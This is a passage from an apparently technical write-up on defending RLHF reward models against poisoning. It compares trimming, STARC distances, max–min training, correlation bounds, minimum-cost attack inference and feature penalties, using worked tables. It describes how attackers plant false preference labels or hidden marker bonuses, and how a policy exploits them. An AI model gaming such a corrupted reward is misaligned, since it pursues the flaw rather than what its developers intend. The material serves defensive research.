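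R³M's guarantee gives little protection here, because it limits the average squared error, while the loss bound depends on the largest error.

#### A shaping term can restore what the defence removed

Policy-invariant shaping preserves these guarantees because it adds the same amount to every response to a given prompt. It also leaves Zhou and colleagues' pessimistic policy unchanged, since their objective subtracts the reference policy's score, which cancels the added amount.

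A learned shaping term can bring back corruption that trimming removed from the base reward. If the developer fits an unconstrained Φ to the original labels, Φ learns exactly the difference that trimming removed, and the policy trains on R* + δ_L. The developer should fit Φ only to the comparisons that remain after trimming, with the same robust loss as the reward model.

### A known size of corruption

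A developer with a trusted copy of the reward model may be able to say how far the scores could have moved, even without knowing how many labels are false. Measuring this movement by the distance between the two lists of scores can be badly misleading. Multiplying any reward R by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost identical as lists of numbers but have opposite preferences. Adding 100 to every score creates an enormous distance without changing any preference.

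STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid both problems. The calculation first replaces each reward with a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. It then rescales that version to a length of 1 and measures the distance between the results. For single responses to one prompt, standardising can mean subtracting the average score. The table applies this to the earlier responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2.

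| Rewards for A, B and C | Ordinary distance from the true rewards | STARC distance, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (halved) | 0.65 | 0 |
| −2.0, −2.2, −2.8 (all lowered by 3) | 5.20 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 (attacked) | 0.87 | 1.86 |

The ordinary distance makes the attack look much less serious than lowering all the scores by 3, which is harmless. The STARC distance is zero for the harmless change and close to its maximum of 2 for the attack. A distance of 2 would mean that every preference was reversed. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns the policies can earn.

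That guarantee does not cover training with a KL penalty. The STARC distance between a reward function and the same function halved is zero, but with a KL penalty, halving the rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A developer who trains with a fixed β and without group normalisation should therefore report the change in scale separately.

#### Training for the worst reward in a set

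Once the developer has a set of possible true rewards, they can use max–min training to prepare the policy for the worst of them. An adversary picks the reward in the set under which the current policy does worst, the developer trains the policy to do better under that reward, and the two steps repeat. Liu and colleagues show that the KL penalty is equivalent to max–min training over one particular set of rewards.

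Liu and colleagues argue that an adversary wastes effort if the set contains many rewards that differ only by shaping. In their example, two actions, a₁ and a₂, both lead from the first of two states to the second. Their rewards, r₁ and r₂, can each be anywhere between 0 and 1. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. The method therefore projects the square of possible rewards onto a line, with one point for each difference. One projection sets r₂ to zero, and another centres the two rewards on zero.

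Their Theorem 3.3 states that the projection leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, but this is false in this example. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses a₁.

| Set of rewards | Worst-case return | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original square | 0 | Any policy |
| Line with r₂ = 0 | −p | Always a₂ |
| Line centred on zero | −\|p − ½\| | Each action half the time |

In the square, the worst case is that both rewards are zero, and all policies then do equally badly. The projections subtract a different amount from each possible reward. This doesn't change how policies rank under any one reward, but it changes which reward is worst. The theorem avoids this through a convention that shaping must not shift any policy's return, which the projections don't satisfy. Liu and colleagues enforce the convention with a start state whose potential is zero and an extra term in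 the training loss.

With any max–min defence, adding the same policy-invariant shaping term to every reward in the set shifts all the worst-case returns equally, so the robust policy stays the same. The robust policy can change if each candidate reward gets its own shaping term, even when every term is policy-invariant. Subtracting the reference policy's return under each candidate prevents this. In the example, a reference policy that chooses each action half the time gives the result in the last row, whichever projection the developer uses.

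#### What removing the shaping achieved

Liu and colleagues' method scored higher than standard robust training on all eight tasks they tested, including five simulated robots and two Atari games. With KL regularisation, for example, the return for a simulated cheetah rose from 1,583 to 3,288. The team also ran the max–min training directly in a small grid world. There, a persistent share of the standard adversary's updates went into shaping that could not affect the policy. Projection reduced that share almost to zero, and the policy's worst-case return rose.

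To test robustness, the team added random shifts to the rewards of four walking robots during training, so that moving backwards could also be rewarded, then evaluated the policies on the original reward. The results for the two-legged Walker2d, with a shift radius of 3, are the most informative because they cover several projections.

| Training reward | Return on the original reward |
|---|---|
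| Standard robust training | −260 |
| Random shaping term | −226 |
| Simple projection that ignores the shape of the reward set | −199 |
| Full method | −188 |

The full method lost less, but all four policies failed. On unperturbed rewards, the same robot's returns were about 2,900 with standard robust training and 3,400 with the full method.

The team also added the removed shaping back in stages. The return was −197 with a quarter of it restored, −207 with half and −252 with three quarters. In theory, these rewards all have the same optimal policies, so the differences come from training that stopped before reaching the optimum. Policy-invariant shaping can therefore change how much wrong rewards harm a finite training run. The shifts were random, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work against a deliberate attack.

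#### Limiting the attack by correlation

One can also define the set as every true reward that has at least a certain correlation with the base reward on the reference policy's responses. This definition suits an attack on rare responses. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.8, and an attacker adds a bonus of 5 for a marker that appears at random in one response out of 1,000. The correlation between the corrupted and true rewards is still 0.98.

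Max–min training over this set can resist the attack, because it demands more evidence from policies that depart further from the reference policy. Measure rewards in standard deviations, and let m be the policy's average gain in base reward over the reference policy. Geometry gives its guaranteed gain in true reward as

κm − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − m²)

where κ is the assumed correlation and χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Compare a policy that always writes the marker with one that ignores the marker and chooses only from the better half of responses, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution.

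| Policy | Gain in base reward | Guaranteed gain | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the marker | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chooses from the better half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The base reward strongly favours the marker, while the max–min objective favours the better responses. These figures are derived, and the protection depends on assuming a low enough correlation. A developer could estimate the correlation by having trusted people rate a sample of responses, but a sample of 500 would miss the marker 61% of the time. In those cases the measured correlation would be perfect, and a developer who used it would get no protection.

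Policy-invariant shaping can instead make the correlation misleadingly low. If it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the correlation over all prompts falls from 0.98 to 0.37, although the ranking of responses to each prompt is the same. Subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation removes this effect.

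### A known aim

An attacker who wants one particular policy and changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a recognisable pattern. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use this pattern in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* to infer what the true rewards could have been. Their attacker knows the true rewards and makes the smallest total squared change that leaves a target policy better than every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards.

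One prompt with four possible responses is enough to show the idea. The attacker wants the policy to choose response C, with a margin of 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.733 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The smallest attack raises C and lowers A and B until both are exactly 0.1 below it. D was already further below, so the attacker doesn't change it. Only A and B are exactly 0.1 below C, so they are the responses that the attacker may have lowered. The true rewards must be 0.633 + a for A, 0.633 + b for B and 0.733 − a − b for C, where a and b are unknown to the learner but can't be negative.

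If the policy chose C more often than A, a large a would make its true reward extremely low, and the same goes for B and b. The defence therefore requires the policy to choose A and B each at least as often as C. Among these policies, it picks the one with the highest poisoned reward, which chooses A, B and C a third of the time each. That policy's true reward is 0.67, compared with 0.2 for the attacker's policy and 1.0 for the best one.

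#### The certificate and the published example

The defence guarantees that its policy's true score is at least as high as its poisoned score, which the learner can calculate. In the four-response example, both are 0.67. Banihashem and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. In this example, the limit is 0.42 and the actual shortfall is 0.33.

Their own example is a chain of four states in which an agent moves left or right. The journal version, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), gives these scores:

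| | Best policy | Attacker's policy | Defence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Poisoned rewards | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The caption above this table swaps two scores. It gives the attacker's policy −0.42 under the poisoned rewards and 0.11 under the true ones, which cannot be right because that policy is supposed to be the best one under the poisoned rewards. The values in the table come from recalculating all six scores using the rewards, transition probabilities and policies in the figure. By these values, the defence recovers about 59% of the score lost to the attack.

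The guarantee depends on what the attacker minimises. The journal version shows that it holds for the sum of absolute changes in reward and for the squared measure used here, and the defence is efficient to compute in both cases. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, no guarantee is possible for some poisoned rewards. If the learner knows nothing about what the attacker minimises, no guarantee is ever possible. An attacker who flips preference labels probably minimises the number of flips or the risk of discovery, and the resulting changes in reward need not minimise any of these measures.

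#### The margin

The learner also needs an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defence finds no suspicious ties and returns the attacker's policy. If it is too high, the defence can lower the true reward even when there was no attack. In the four-response example, A's true reward is 0.2 higher than B's. A learner that sees these true rewards but allows for a margin of 0.2 would suspect an attack in favour of A and choose each of the two half the time, which lowers the true reward from 1.0 to 0.9.

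An attacker who knows the limit can choose a larger margin, though this requires changing the rewards more. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a repeated game against an attacker who adapts. One of its algorithms learns the defence's parameter over T rounds, with a total shortfall on the order of √T compared with always using the best parameter. The average shortfall per round becomes small after many rounds, but a developer who trains a policy only once has no later rounds in which to recover.

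#### Exact shaping preserves the defence

Potential-based shaping with a zero final potential shifts the score of every policy by the same constant. Margins, ties and the ranking of the policies that satisfy the defence's conditions therefore stay the same, so the defence policy does not change. The smallest attack on the shaped reward makes the same changes as the smallest attack on the original, so the order of attack and shaping makes no difference. These results follow from the published definitions.

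However, the developer has to subtract what shaping added to the poisoned score before using that score as a lower limit on the true score. If shaping adds 0.3 to all four responses, the defence policy's poisoned score rises from 0.67 to 0.97, but its true score is still 0.67.

A residual is more serious because it can break the ties. The table shows the effect of adding 0.02 to a single poisoned reward when the learner assumes a margin of at most 0.1.

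| Response with 0.02 added | Smallest gap behind C | Responses the defence suspects | Resulting policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | A and B | A, B and C equally | 0.67 |
| A | 0.08 | A | A and C equally | 0.60 |
| B | 0.08 | B | B and C equally | 0.50 |
| C | 0.12 | None | Always C | 0.20 |

In the last row, a shaping error of 0.02 lets the attacker succeed completely. The certificate also fails in the two rows above, because the policy never chooses one of the responses whose reward the attacker lowered. If that response had been far better than the others, the defence would have missed it.

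Banihashem and colleagues measured a similar effect by adding random noise to the rewards of two small environments. Noise added after the attack hurt the defence more than noise added before it, because it made the defence miss some of the ties. Allowing gaps to differ by up to 0.1 instead of 0.0001 helped, but it can lower performance when there is no noise. A developer who shapes the reward could allow a difference of 2α‖ρ‖, the most by which the residual can change a gap. Running the defence on the base reward, without the shaping term, is simpler.

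None of this obviously extends to large language models. The defence requires the exact reward for every action in every state, and Banihashem and colleagues leave learned approximations to future work. A reward model trained on poisoned labels would also rarely produce exact ties.

### A known fault

If an audit has found the feature that the reward model wrongly favours, the developer can subtract a penalty for it. This requires no theory about the attacker, but it requires an accurate estimate of the bonus that the reward model gives the feature. Hahm and colleagues' reward model gave the keyword "AI" a bonus of about 0.61. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.56, leaving a bonus of 0.05, and the reference policy uses the keyword in 10% of its responses. The optimal policy would use the keyword in 23% of its responses with a β of 0.05, and in over 99.9% with Chu's β of 0.004.

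For a meaningless marker, the developer can choose a penalty that is clearly larger than necessary, but this would be a mistake for a feature that is sometimes appropriate. For example, a large penalty for naming a brand would stop the policy from naming it even when a user asked which company makes a product.

Length is even harder to correct for, because longer answers are often better. Suppose each extra token adds 0.001 to the true reward on average, and an attack adds another 0.002 per token to the reward model's score. A regression of scores on length gives a slope of 0.003. Subtracting this whole length effect would remove the attack, but also 0.3 of genuine reward from an answer with 300 useful extra tokens. Comparing answers of equal quality but different lengths would isolate the false 0.002.

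#### The repair gives up policy invariance

A penalty, like a learned shaping term that removes an attack, has to change the ranking of responses, so it cannot be policy-invariant. But a developer can correct the base reward first and then add policy-invariant shaping, which preserves the optimal policy of the corrected reward. If the penalty is instead part of MeRLa's shaping term, the conservation loss weakens it. In the earlier example, the loss left only about 30% of the needed correction.

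A learned shaping term needs refitting after the base reward is repaired. Suppose the base reward had a false bonus of 2 for praising a brand, and the developer fitted an unconstrained Φ to clean labels. Φ then contains a penalty of 2 that cancels the bonus. If the developer later removes the bonus from the base reward but keeps the old Φ, the policy trains on R* − δ, which wrongly penalises praising the brand by 2, even though each repair was correct on its own.

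A penalty also belongs before any bounded transformation. Suppose an attack adds a false bonus of 5 to a response whose honest score is 0. Subtracting 5 before applying PAR, with a reference score of 0, gives the correct reward of 0.5. Subtracting 5 afterwards gives −4.0, which lowers the reward far more than the attack had raised it.

#### Searching for faults and retraining

When a developer suspects a fault but does not know what it is, the search by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues for poor responses with high scores can help repair the fault as well as find it. They add these responses to the reward model's training data as losing answers, and the retrained model should no longer reward the weaknesses that the search found.

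The number of corrective comparisons matters if the false ones are still in the data. Suppose 3,500 false pairs favour a brand, and the responses are otherwise equally good. With 350 corrective pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula still gives the brand a bonus of ln(3,500/350), or about 2.3. Removing the bonus takes 3,500 corrective pairs, one for each false pair. Deleting the false pairs is much more efficient if the developer can identify them.

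The search should use the shaped reward the policy will receive. A threshold can turn a false lead of 0.01 into one of 3, and a search on the base reward might not treat the 0.01 lead as a fault. A learned Φ can also reward poor responses that the base model scores correctly. Retraining the base model on these cases would not fix an error in Φ.

This approach is not guaranteed to find every fault, and removing a bias can also reduce quality, as it did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

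### Matching the defence to the attack

The attacker's route determines which assumption the developer can justify. If the attack comes through labels from untrusted annotators, the developer can assume a limit on the share of false comparisons. A developer with a trusted copy of the reward model can estimate how large the corruption is, but only on the prompts and responses it compares. Assuming a minimum-cost attack is suitable for a small system with an explicit table of rewards. If the reward model comes from an untrusted supplier and there is no trusted copy, the developer can only search for faults and repair the ones it finds.

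| Assumption about the attack | Guarantee | Effect of shaping | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a known share of the comparisons is false | A limit on the loss that grows with the share, and is often too large to be useful with many features | None if policy-invariant. A Φ fitted to the untrimmed labels can restore the attack | The scores for some feature change sharply when the developer trims slightly more data |
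| The true reward lies in a known set | The best worst-case return over the set | None if every reward in the set gets the same policy-invariant term. Separate terms can change the robust policy | A trusted copy gives scores outside the set |
| The true reward has at least a known correlation with the base reward | A minimum gain that falls as the policy departs from the reference policy | Invariant shaping can distort the correlation unless the developer subtracts each prompt's average | Trusted ratings of the reference policy's responses show a lower correlation |
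| The attacker made the smallest change that produces a target policy | A true score at least as high as the poisoned score | Exact shaping preserves the policy but shifts the certificate. A residual can break the defence | No ties at the margin, or a defence policy identical to the undefended one |
| The attacker rewarded a known feature | Removal of the bonus, if the estimate is accurate | Invariant shaping preserves the repair. An old Φ can overcorrect it | The feature still spreads during training, or disappears where users ask for it |
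| The reward model has unknown faults that a search can find | None | The search has to use the shaped reward | Each new search finds more poor responses with high scores |
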